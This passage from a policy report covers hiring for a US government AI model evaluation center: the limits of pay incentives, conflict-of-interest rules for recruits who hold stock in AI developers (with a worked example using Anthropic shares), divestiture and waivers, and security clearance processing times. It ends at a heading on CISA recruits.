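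If low pay were the only obstacle, agencies would presumably have requested more of these pay exceptions. Lack of awareness only partly explains why they didn't, since OPM issued guidance in 2024 on pay for AI staff that covered incentives, special rates and critical pay, as FedScoop reported. OPM also approved as many recruitment waivers as agencies requested, so it was not turning them away.

Pay may still matter despite the low numbers. Agencies approved ordinary incentives of up to 25 percent without asking OPM, so the waiver count excludes them. The old rules for critical position pay were narrow, and some managers may have decided a request was not worth the effort. Others may have had no money, since bonuses come out of an agency's existing budget. The 2026 changes removed some of the paperwork and legal restrictions but provided no new funds. If agencies still make little use of these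 tools in 2027, tight budgets will seem a more likely explanation.

Mahmood argues that pay is one of several problems, along with slow hiring, low prestige and the need to sell shares. Many AI researchers choose an employer for its mission or start-up feel, and Mahmood doubts that the federal government appeals to them. Some of the evidence is thin. The source for the government's low prestige is a 1955 article. Mahmood also cites a survey in which only 47 percent of government workers believed their workplace meaningfully recognized differences in performance, but a survey of existing employees cannot show why others stayed away.

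These explanations also apply to different people. A senior engineer at an AI developer may care most about stock, while a recent PhD may prefer an employer that can promise a start date. A former military hacker with a current clearance may find $187,000 attractive. A professor can avoid the federal salary by coming on loan. Pay is probably the deciding factor for the engineer and matters less to the others.

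Better pay cannot help the center hire while it has no open jobs, and it would reduce the number of people the center could afford. Giving a $49,300 incentive to each of the 43 people its budget might support would cost about $2.1 million a year, enough to employ six more evaluators at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee.

When hiring resumes, the center should reserve the expert appointments for the few people it would otherwise lose to a developer, such as someone who can lead its cyber tests. Incentives of 25 to 50 percent would do more for engineers in band IV, who may have good outside offers but whose pay is well below the yearly limit. Candidates who would accept the normal salary do not need an incentive, and the rules do not allow one unless the job would be hard to fill without it.

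The center could also collect better evidence on why candidates don't join. Whenever a candidate withdraws or declines an offer, the manager should record the main reason, how long the candidate had been waiting, and the salary and stock in any competing offer, listed separately. After 20 or 30 such cases, the center would know whether to ask Congress for higher salaries or fix its hiring process first. The same records could support a request to OPM for special rates or critical position pay.

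## Screening recruits from AI developers for conflicts of interest

An engineer who joins the center from an AI company may still own stock in that company worth far more than a federal salary. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion after its shares began trading in November 2026. That averages about $44 million each, although a typical engineer probably has much less, because early employees usually own far more than recent ones. A federal employee who tests Anthropic's models can generally hold at most $15,000 of its stock without special permission.

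Ethics officials check a recruit against five sets of rules, usually in this order:

| Rule | What it restricts | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disclosure | Nothing by itself, but it reveals the other problems | Throughout the job |
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Work that affects the employee's own finances | As long as the employee has the interest |
| 5 CFR 2635.502 | Work on matters involving a recent employer | One year after leaving that employer |
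| 5 CFR 2635.503 | The same work, after an unusual exit payment of more than $10,000 | Two years after the payment |
| 18 U.S.C. 209 | Outside pay for government work | Throughout the job |

An engineer can comply with one conflict-of-interest rule and still be restricted by another. Selling all their stock, for example, resolves the conflict under section 208 but does not shorten the one-year restriction on work involving a former employer.

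### Financial disclosure

Most evaluators whose work could affect a company's finances file a confidential report, Office of Government Ethics (OGE) Form 450, within 30 days of starting. The most senior staff file a public report, OGE Form 278e, instead. OGE, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, has an online collection of public reports, waivers and related documents.

The confidential form does not ask what each asset is worth, so it can't show whether a holding is above or below $15,000. It also comes too late to help with the job offer. The ethics office should ask a finalist for the details earlier:

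- the number and class of shares, and any limits on selling them
- options, with their exercise prices and expiry dates
- stock that has not yet vested, and what happens to it on resignation
- severance or other payments connected with leaving
- the holdings and employer of the recruit's spouse

### The bar on matters that affect one's own finances

Section 208 is a criminal law that bars employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a *particular matter* if they know it will have a direct and predictable effect on their finances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains each part of this test. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

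A *particular matter* focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies qualifies, while a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. A test of one developer's unreleased model clearly qualifies. A technical standard for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models probably qualifies, but general advice on using AI safely probably does not.

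*Personal and substantial participation* includes recommending, investigating and giving advice, even if someone else makes the final decision. It also includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. A team leader with too much Anthropic stock therefore can't avoid the conflict by assigning the Anthropic test to someone else and overseeing it. Minor administrative help does not count. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation but can still tell the investigators how many people they may hire.

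*A direct and predictable effect* requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, of any size. This requirement is the hardest to apply to AI evaluations, because many results lead to no government action. But some government decisions plainly affect sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos model and later released it to companies, after Secretary Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). An evaluator whose findings inform such a decision could easily affect the value of Anthropic's stock.

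Ethics officials also have more such work to consider than they did a year ago. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as a notable shift for an administration that had taken a nearly hands-off approach to AI. Even a voluntary review could cost a developer money if a poor result delayed a release.

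The law also treats the interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organization the employee works for as the employee's own. An engineer who owns no stock could therefore be unable to test OpenAI's models because a spouse owns OpenAI shares. The same rule covers a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

### Former employers, exit payments and outside pay

Under section 2635.502, employees who left an employer within the past year should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. An engineer who resigns from Anthropic in January and joins the center in July has six months of this restriction left, while one who joins immediately after resigning has a full year.

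This restriction is easier to lift than the criminal one. The agency can authorize the engineer to take part if the government's need outweighs the concern about impartiality. Officials consider how sensitive the matter is, how much judgment the engineer would exercise and whether someone else could do the work. They might let a former Anthropic engineer explain how to connect testing software to an Anthropic model, but not decide whether the model passed.

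An *unusual exit payment* leads to a longer restriction. This is a payment of more than $10,000, outside the employer's established pay and benefits programs, that the employer decides to make after learning that the person may take a government job. Suppose a developer normally cancels unvested stock when people resign, but lets one engineer keep $80,000 of it because the engineer is joining the center. The engineer would have to stay out of matters involving the developer for two years, unless the agency granted a waiver. The two-year rule would not apply if the developer let everyone who resigned keep their unvested stock.

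Section 209 bars outside payments for an employee's government work. In 1990 the Supreme Court decided in *Crandon v. United States* that the ban did not cover severance that Boeing had paid to employees before they joined the government. A bonus paid before federal work begins may therefore trigger only the two-year restriction, while monthly payments during that work to make up for the lower salary would be a crime for both the company and the engineer. Employees can generally stay in a former employer's genuine pension, health or stock plan, because such benefits reward earlier work.

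### How the rules treat each kind of equity

The exemption for small holdings covers publicly traded securities. The regulation defines securities to include common and preferred stock but does not mention options, stock units or profit units. An engineer who owns $14,000 of listed shares can therefore test the company's model, but the exemption does not cover an option worth $500.

| Holding | Can the small-holdings exemption apply? | What usually happens on leaving the company |
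|---|---|---|
| Vested shares, listed company | Yes | The engineer keeps them and can sell when any lock-up ends |
| Vested shares, private company | No | The engineer keeps them, but may need the company's consent to sell |
| Vested options | No | The engineer must often exercise them within a few months or lose them |
| Unvested stock units | No | The engineer usually forfeits them |
| Profit units | No | It depends on the contract |

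*Options* give someone the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If the company is listed, the engineer can exercise the options, sell the shares and end the conflict. If it is private, exercising them costs money and leaves the engineer with shares that may be hard to sell. Letting the options expire also ends the conflict, but the engineer gives up whatever they were worth.

*Unvested stock units* are promises of shares that an employee receives by staying at the company. An employee who resigns forfeits them, so they are often a reason not to leave rather than an ethics problem. If an employee takes leave instead and keeps the units, their finances still depend on the company's success, even where the Justice Department has allowed the arrangement, as it has for the US Tech Force. If the units keep vesting during government service, officials also have to consider whether the company is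 paying the employee for that service.

*Profit units*, which OpenAI long used to pay its staff, entitle the holder to part of a company's future profits or growth in value. A government decision can raise or lower their value, so they are a financial interest under section 208 even though the holder does not own ordinary shares. Ethics officials need to read the contract to find out whether the holder keeps the units after resigning and whether the holder can sell them.

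Money that a company owes a government employee may not create a conflict of interest under section 208. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency has a guaranteed pension of $500 a month from a waste company. The engineer can inspect that company without violating section 208 because the inspection will not affect the company's ability to pay the pension. The impartiality rule may still apply. A fixed bonus from a large AI developer, payable next spring whatever happens to its models, would probably be treated similarly.

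### Testing a competitor's model

An engineer who owns Anthropic stock can sometimes test an OpenAI model. The exemption rises to $25,000 if the only conflict comes from publicly traded shares in companies that are affected by a matter but are not parties to it. In the regulation's example, a member of a government advisory committee reviews a new lung cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. The member can take part even though the new drug would reduce that company's sales.

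An engineer with $20,000 of Anthropic stock could therefore test an unreleased OpenAI model. The same engineer could not work on a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models if Anthropic were a party to it, because the limit would then be $15,000. Shares in several affected companies also count together, so an evaluator with $10,000 of stock in each of two developers would be over the limit for a joint test of both.

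Above $25,000, the answer depends on whether the test would directly and predictably affect Anthropic. If the center found a serious flaw and OpenAI postponed its release, some customers might choose Anthropic instead. But that effect would require several steps, and the regulation excludes effects that depend on speculative events. The drug example involved only two competing products, so the effect on the second company was much clearer.

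Ethics officials could reasonably let the engineer run a public benchmark on an OpenAI model already on sale. They would probably refuse a pre-release test that could delay a launch, especially if the engineer owned millions of dollars of Anthropic stock. The engineer should get the answer in writing before starting, because the criminal law applies to individual employees and only rarely to officials who gave them bad advice.

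### A worked example: 180 Anthropic shares

Anthropic's Class A shares had no public market before the company went public, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it planned to list them on Nasdaq, and trading began in November. The listing made the small-holdings exemption available for these shares.

Suppose an evaluator at the center owns 180 Class A shares and no other stock in AI companies. At the offer price of $83, the shares are worth $14,940, which is $60 below the limit. If the price rises above $83.33, the evaluator's holding exceeds the limit.

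| Date | Share price | Value of 180 shares | Within $15,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial offering | $83.00 | $14,940 | Yes |
| Opening of first trading day | $111.50 | $20,070 | No |
| Close of first trading day | About $97.11 | About $17,480 | No |
| Close on November 20 | $88.30 | $15,894 | No |
| December 4 | About $120 | About $21,700 | No |

The opening price and the November 20 price come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Associated Press reported the 17 percent first-day gain. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing and were about 45 percent above it on December 4. The drop would have briefly put the evaluator back under the limit.

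The regulation has an almost identical example, in which an employee's stock rises from less than $15,000 to $17,500. Once the employee knows the value is over the limit, they must stop working on matters involving the company, get a waiver or sell the excess. With a standing order for a broker to sell whenever the holding passes $15,000, the employee would not have to watch the price every day. On December 4, the evaluator could have kept 124 shares and sold 56.

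The government raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in 2002, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). The exemption for securities still appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2025) last December, but an evaluator whose holdings are only $60 below the limit should ask the ethics office to confirm the current amount. Shares owned by a spouse or minor children also count, so 120 shares owned by the evaluator and 60 by a spouse are treated the same as 180 owned by the evaluator alone.

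If Anthropic were still private, the evaluator could not have used the exemption, regardless of what the shares were worth. An evaluator with even one share would have had to sell it or obtain a waiver before testing an Anthropic model, or else recuse themselves.

### Lock-ups and private shares

Recruits cannot always sell their shares when they want to, because a *lock-up* usually prevents employees and other early shareholders from selling for a period after a company goes public. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. On the first trading day, current and former employees, consultants, directors and officers, excluding the founders, could sell up to about 315 million shares in total. An amended filing from November 10 capped these early sales at 10 percent of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*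 (2026).

More shares become available on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2. By the last date, holders will have been able to sell about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion that the lock-up covers. That total includes shares from options, stock units and convertible notes. Another 1.7 billion become available after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, and the rest follow in stages over the next year.

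These are totals for large groups of shareholders, so they do not show how much one engineer can sell. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 shares and could sell a tenth of them on the first day. At the December 4 price, the remaining 9,000 would be worth more than $1 million, and the engineer still could not test Anthropic's models. Someone with 180 shares might be able to sell enough immediately. Recruits should therefore bring their own lock-up agreement to the ethics office rather than rely on news reports of the release dates.

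Private shares can be even harder to sell. Before Anthropic went public, it warned that any transfer its board had not approved was "void and will not be recognized on our books and records", as Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported. Someone who sold shares without approval might have believed the conflict was over while still legally owning them. For shares in a developer that is still private, the ethics office should ask for written proof that the company recognizes the sale.

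An agency can order an employee to sell shares if the conflict would seriously interfere with the job. It normally has to set a deadline of no more than 90 days, but it can allow longer for unusual hardship. A lock-up is a good reason to ask for more time. The center could also agree on a later start date, or hire the engineer for other work until the shares can be sold.

### Recusal when there are few developers

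*Recusal* means staying out of a matter. It costs the employee nothing and can begin immediately, so it is the simplest remedy for someone with one minor conflict. A recusal does not always have to be in writing, but the center should require a written one so that managers know which work to assign to someone else.

Recusal works less well for AI evaluation because so few companies build the most advanced models. The center has testing agreements with at least five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An engineer who must avoid only Anthropic's models can still test the other developers' models. But if the engineer's Anthropic stock also creates a conflict in evaluating competitors' models, the engineer can do almost no pre-release testing.

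For an engineer with $1 million of listed Anthropic stock who left the company last month, the center's tasks might divide like this:

| Task | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Test an unreleased Anthropic model | No |
| Compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | No |
| Test an unreleased OpenAI model | Probably not |
| Set a danger threshold for the most advanced models | Probably not |
| Maintain general software for running tests | Probably yes |
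| Advise ordinary businesses on securing AI agents | Probably yes |
| Interview an applicant who works at Anthropic | Yes |

The engineer probably could not help set the threshold because it would affect only a few companies. The regulations exempt matters that affect a whole class of companies, but only for up to $25,000 of stock in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies together. The interview is possible because a separate exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets employees take part in hiring someone from a listed company in which they own stock.

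Recusal also creates work for colleagues, who have to check each assignment, keep restricted results away from the engineer and find someone else with the same skills. If the engineer is the center's best specialist in hacking tests, the center may have hired someone who can't do the work it most needs. A team leader's recusal is worse, because another manager has to supervise every test that the leader cannot.

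Before making an offer, a manager should therefore list the first year's likely assignments and ask the ethics office to mark those the engineer would be barred from doing. If more than about half of the assignments are marked, the manager should rewrite the job or make selling the stock a condition of taking it.

### Selling stock and deferring the tax

*Divestiture* ends a conflict under section 208 because the employee no longer has anything to gain or lose, but it can be expensive. An engineer who sold 10,000 Anthropic shares at the November 20 closing price would have missed a gain of about $320,000 by December 4, more than the highest salary the center can offer. The price could just as easily have fallen, but many employees of AI companies expect their stock to rise and will treat a forced sale as a large cost.

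The other cost is capital gains tax. If the 10,000 shares are worth $1.2 million and the engineer's tax basis (usually the purchase price plus any amount already taxed as income) is $200,000, selling them would produce a $1 million gain. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains, the engineer would owe $238,000, plus any state tax.

A *certificate of divestiture* lets the engineer postpone the federal tax. OGE issues it when an employee needs to sell to comply with the ethics rules. The employee must put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified investment funds within 60 days. The engineer pays the tax later, when selling the new investments.

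The order of events is very important:

1. *Start the job.* The certificate is for federal employees, so someone who sells before joining the government normally cannot get one.

2. *Stay out of the conflicting work.* Recusal protects the engineer while the ethics office prepares the request.

3. *Get the certificate.* An employee who sells first loses the tax benefit.

4. *Sell and reinvest.* With a lock-up, the engineer may have to do this in several stages.

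A well-meaning recruit who sells everything on the day of the job offer could lose the chance to postpone a six-figure tax bill. Managers should warn finalists about this early and refer them to a tax adviser.

A certificate of divestiture is less useful for people whose stock has already created a tax bill. Stock units are usually taxed as salary when the employee receives the shares, and the certificate postpones tax only on later gains. Special government employees cannot use it.

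The engineer should also finish selling before seeing any confidential test results. Federal employees can break insider-trading law by trading on nonpublic information they learn at work. An evaluator who saw that an unreleased Anthropic model had failed a safety test and sold Anthropic shares the next day would have a serious legal problem, even if the ethics office had been asking for the sale for months.

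Recruits can put the money in a diversified mutual fund without creating a conflict of interest, because employees may work on matters that affect companies in the fund. The same is true of a fund that concentrates on technology stocks only if the employee's combined holdings in all such funds in the same sector are no more than $50,000.

### Waivers and special government employees

An agency can also give an employee a *waiver*, written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest. Under section 208(b)(1), the employee must first disclose the interest in full. The official responsible for the appointment must then decide that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the employee's work. Officials look at the value of the holding, its share of the employee's wealth and the importance of the employee's role. They should consult the Office of Government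 Ethics (OGE) where practicable.

The best-known waivers for AI work went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a *special government employee* (SGE), a status limited to 130 days a year. When Trump chose him, Fortune (2024) reported that the appointment would not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets. But Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks himself.

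The White House gave David Sacks two ethics waivers in 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the first, from March, which covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The second, from June, dealt with his AI investments, according to Loizos's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (2025). Sacks sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

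Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. A White House spokeswoman replied that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and that his insights were an "invaluable asset", according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because, as the same article noted, his public filings gave neither the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes nor the dates of his sales. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website similarly complained that the public could not see the financial report behind the March waiver. Sacks resigned from the position in March 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group.

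An ordinary evaluator should not expect similar treatment. Sacks advised on policy for whole industries, while an evaluator tests particular companies' products. His first waiver also compared his holdings with his total wealth, which favors rich people with many investments. A $2 million stake might be 1 percent of a venture capitalist's assets, but an engineer with $300,000 of stock in a former employer may own little else and so have a weaker case for a waiver.

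In another 2026 case, closer to an evaluator's work, the government let an unnamed investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission keep stock in companies under investigation, which alarmed ethics experts, according to Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026). A waiver for someone who tests a developer's models would probably draw the same criticism. If the center grants one, it should limit the waiver to a named task and publish the reasons and the approximate value of the stock.

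SGE status gives a recruit less freedom than the Sacks case might suggest, because Section 208 still applies. A part-time adviser with too much Anthropic stock must also get a waiver, qualify for an exemption or sell the stock. The main advantage is that, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), private employers can pay SGEs for time they spend on government work. A day counts towards the 130-day limit if the person receives government pay or does more than trivial work, according to the same letter.

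SGE status therefore suits someone who advises the center a few days a month on how to design its tests, but not a full-time evaluator.

### Keeping experts without letting shareholders decide

The strongest argument for relaxing the rules is that the people who best understand the most advanced models usually work for the companies that build them. They know how those models are trained, which tests developers already run and where a model might have abilities that tests don't reveal. Someone who wants to serve for only a year or two may see little reason to sell stock that took five years to earn.

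There is little evidence on how many people the rules deter. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) notice is the closest thing to an official admission that such rules deter recruits. The commission abolished an extra restriction on former employees in September 2026, partly because it had "chilled" the recruitment of technologists and economists. But that restriction applied to people leaving the agency, and the notice does not estimate how many candidates the agency lost.

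The argument for strict rules is also strong. Without them, people who own part of a developer could help decide whether its models are safe, or find fault with a rival's. Most would probably try to be fair, but nobody could check if the results were secret, and much of the government's testing of models' hacking ability is now secret. Anthropic accepts the principle. Its registration statement describes the members of the trust that helps oversee the company as "financially disinterested".

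Selling stock does not remove every reason for bias. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his equity to leave Anthropic and then publicly warned about the pressure on AI companies to cut corners. Anthropic might doubt that someone in that position would judge its models fairly, even though they no longer hold shares. The one-year rule on former employers partly addresses this because it covers resentment as well as loyalty.

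The center does not need every expert to judge models. A former Anthropic engineer who still owns stock could maintain general testing software and teach colleagues how developers train their systems, while people without a conflict run the tests and interpret the results. The center should require anyone who leads tests of a developer's models, or signs off on the findings, to sell their stock in every developer it tests. It could let them wait until a lock-up ends, but they should not start those duties until they have sold the stock.

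## Getting a clearance processed

For classified work, the clearance is usually the slowest part of hiring. An engineer who has never held one will probably wait five months to a year between accepting an offer and running a first classified test.

### One case from form to briefing

Suppose the center makes a tentative offer to an engineer from an AI company. The job is to test models' hacking abilities, and it requires a Top Secret clearance with SCI access.

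The engineer starts with Standard Form 86, a questionnaire that covers about ten years and includes questions about foreign travel. People typically need three to ten days to complete it, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), and another two to five if they have to correct a mistake. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) told GAO that it finds errors in 5 percent of applications, while the US Agency for International Development found them in half. A researcher who has spoken at conferences in several countries should look up the travel dates before the offer arrives.

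A simpler form is being introduced, but DCSA collected only a little over 300 copies between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform.

In *initiation*, the Commerce Department's security office checks the form, adds fingerprints and sends the case to DCSA. DCSA rejects the case if the fingerprints are missing or the office requested the wrong level of investigation. That happened to 2.9 percent of cases in the same three months, and rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. A government shutdown can also stop cases at this stage. When funding lapsed in October 2025, DCSA announced on its website that it could not submit contractors' requests until Congress passed a budget.

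DCSA then carries out the background investigation, as it does for about 95 percent of federal cases, though the NSA can investigate its own recruits. Investigators check criminal, financial and employment records, interview the engineer, and talk to colleagues, friends and neighbors. A case can stall if the engineer has lived abroad, where records are harder to check, or if a former manager doesn't return calls.

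After the investigation, a separate official decides the case by weighing the findings under the 13 national guidelines. This step is called *adjudication*. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, so Commerce would normally decide this one. DCSA makes 85 percent of all federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), but mostly because it handles military staff and defense contractors. Adjudicators may need more information about a debt or a foreign relative before they can decide. If they intend to refuse the clearance, they have to give the engineer their reasons and a chance to respond.

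*SCI approval* is separate from a Top Secret clearance. The center has to nominate the engineer and explain why the work requires intelligence material. An official with authority from an intelligence agency decides, usually on the basis of the same investigation. A security officer then briefs the engineer, who signs a nondisclosure agreement. Nominations can be slow. In March 2026, contractors complained to NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on industrial security, that inefficiencies in SCI nominations at the military departments had gone unresolved for more than a year. Commerce runs its own nominations, so its delays may be longer or shorter.

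Some agencies also require a polygraph. The NSA and the CIA normally require one for their own staff, but many people with SCI access elsewhere never take one. An evaluator at the center might need a polygraph if the NSA made it a condition of joint work, so the manager should ask the NSA before advertising the job. Polygraph backlogs are one reason some candidates wait six months to a year, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026).

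Once cleared, the engineer enters *continuous vetting*. Computer systems regularly check criminal, financial and other records, and officials look into any alert. This has replaced the full reinvestigations that cleared staff used to face every few years. DCSA stopped offering those, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Cleared staff also have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, which affects researchers who often work with colleagues abroad. Contractors told DCSA officials in 2026 that an unresolved alert can block someone's move to a new program even while they continue in their old job.

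### How large the backlog is and how long cases take

DCSA had about 259,000 investigations open in September 2024. By the end of March 2026 it had cut that to 100,696, and the Performance Accountability Council expected the total to fall below 100,000 by the end of September. But by the end of June it had risen by a fifth, to about 121,000. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a June total of over 152,000, and the council does not explain the difference.

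Both counts rose because continuous vetting produced more alerts that needed investigation and because the military and other agencies sent in a surge of new requests. Open cases from the alerts tripled in three months, from 9,000 to 27,000. Investigations kept getting faster, but the council warned that the larger backlog could slow them in the coming quarters.

Officials and news sites quote very different numbers for the length of a Top Secret case. These are the main ones:

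| What the average measures | Cases counted | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA investigation only | Fastest 90% | "By the end of" January–March 2026 | 57 |
| DCSA investigation only | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 90 |
| DCSA investigation only | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 67 |
| DCSA investigation only | All | April–June 2026 | 82 |
| Whole process, all agencies | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 |
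| Whole process, contractors | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 |
| Whole process, contractors | All | Mid-2026 | 243 |

The council first announced a figure of 57 days for investigations in early 2026, but its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter and the same share of cases. The 57 days most likely described only the last weeks of the quarter, so a manager should use the quarterly figures.

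The contractors' figure of 243 days is 186 days longer than the 57-day figure, mostly because the lower figure leaves out initiation and adjudication. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors' cases took 20 days to initiate, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate, so the two omitted steps account for 146 of the 186 days. The other 40 come from the investigation itself, where the contractors' average includes the slowest cases. Adjudication also took more than half the time for contractors' Secret clearances, 117 of 197 days.

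For a civilian hire at Commerce, the 82-day average is the best estimate of how long the investigation will take, because DCSA would investigate the engineer and the figure includes every case. The 126-day adjudication figure for contractors is a poor guide because Commerce makes its own clearance decisions. For the whole process, the closest estimate is the Performance Accountability Council's figure of 148 days for all agencies, down from 205 the quarter before. That figure mostly reflects the Defense Department, which accounts for about 93 percent of the people in the clearance system. The council publishes no separate figure for Commerce, so the manager should ask the department's security office how long its recent adjudications have taken.

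The 148-day average also leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which may include many AI researchers. If investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases and 82 days for all cases, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217. A candidate who studied in two foreign countries and has parents in a third could easily be in that group, so the manager should not promise them 148 days.

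All of these times exceed the government's targets, which are 45 days for a Top Secret investigation and 75 for the whole process.

### GAO's findings on the data and the computer system

The official figures were less reliable until recently. GAO recalculated 42 averages for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 36 were wrong by 1 to 63 percent.

DCSA's method caused 30 of the 36 errors. To find the average for the fastest 90 percent, DCSA should have removed the slowest tenth of cases by total time and then averaged each step for the rest. Instead, it removed the slowest tenth separately for each step. For example, DCSA would drop a case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication from the adjudication average but might keep it in the investigation average. This made every step look faster than it was. At the General Services Administration, initiation appeared to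 take 28 days when the correct average was 36.

DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 and corrected it at the start of fiscal 2025, so the 2026 figures should not contain the error. Averages that cover all cases are not affected by it.

GAO also found that official processing times started only when an applicant submitted the questionnaire. They left out the time spent filling in and correcting the form, which could add up to 15 days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which collects the data, planned to count this time from fiscal 2026. The office did not explicitly accept or reject GAO's recommendation to check agencies' data more systematically.

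The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the government's new computer system for vetting, is years late. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, the year after two breaches exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. The department expected to finish in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2027, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee. It had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by the end of fiscal 2024, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

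GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA has not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or measured the risk of further delay. DCSA officials replied that they develop the software in small steps and that a fixed sequence of tasks would misrepresent their work. GAO's doubts seem justified, because the government postponed at least 46 percent of the vetting reform's milestones that depend on NBIS between April 2025 and January 2026.

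These delays affect hiring because NBIS is supposed to let agencies share vetting records and automate decisions in simple cases, so that adjudicators have more time for difficult ones. A manager hiring in 2027 cannot count on either improvement.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Unclassified work is usually the best use of the waiting time. An agency can make a *preliminary determination*, which lets someone start work after a few quick checks, such as fingerprints and a review of the questionnaire. These determinations took an average of 24 days for the highest tier of investigation between April and June 2026. According to the council, about 80 percent of people being vetted can start this way, but that figure relies on incomplete agency data and includes many low-risk jobs.

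A preliminary determination gives no access to classified information. It also cannot be used for a special-sensitive job, so the center would have to start with a lower designation.

*Interim clearances* give temporary access while the investigation continues. Executive Order 12968 allows them in exceptional circumstances, when the work cannot wait. The agency has to justify the decision in writing and specify which categories of information the person may see. If officials later refuse the full clearance, access ends immediately. Interim access is most realistic at the Secret level. An evaluator might use it to read Secret reports on foreign hackers, but the center should not plan around interim access to SCI. Other agencies do not have to accept an interim clearance, so one from Commerce might not get the engineer into an NSA meeting.

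*Reciprocity* means that one agency accepts a clearance another has granted. Security Executive Agent Directive 7 generally requires this and gives agencies five business days to decide. But an agency can refuse if the last investigation is more than seven years old, if the clearance was interim or came with special conditions, or if new concerns have emerged. It can also require a polygraph that the first agency did not. A hacker who used to work at the Pentagon might transfer a Top Secret clearance to the Commerce Department within a week and still have to wait for SCI approval.

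Nobody knows how well reciprocity works across the government. GAO concluded in 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lacked reliable data on how often agencies grant it. The council reports that transfers take up to two days, but that figure covers only transfers within the Defense Department.

*Recruiting people who are already cleared* uses reciprocity but shrinks the pool of candidates, as it did for two of CAISI's 2026 jobs. The manager should ask the security office to check each finalist's status before making an offer, because some people who believe their clearance is current may have an unresolved alert or have gone too long without access.

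*Priority processing* moves a case ahead of others. DCSA has traditionally charged a somewhat higher fee to speed up its deeper investigations, which a small team could easily afford. But paying the fee speeds up only the investigation. If it cut the investigation's 82 days by a quarter, the engineer would save about three weeks. Priority processing may also help less when many agencies describe their requests as critical, as they did in the spring of 2026. The center could ask Commerce's own adjudicators to take its cases first, which would cost nothing and might save more time.

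*Automation and AI* have helped mainly with simpler cases. DCSA's eVetting service uses fixed rules to approve cases with few or no concerns. Agencies that use it can get people into moderate-risk public trust jobs more than 20 days sooner. The service also has rules for Secret-level cases, but not for the Top Secret ones that matter most to an evaluation team.

DCSA is also trying more advanced AI. An official said it could cut parts of the vetting process "from months to hours" and described using it for "little tiny decisions" that DCSA then brings to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That could save a lot of time sorting records, but someone still has to interview the engineer's former colleagues and judge whether a brother in a foreign ministry is a risk. Top Secret investigations still averaged 82 days in the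 quarter when the official spoke.

### CISA's 250 waiting recruits
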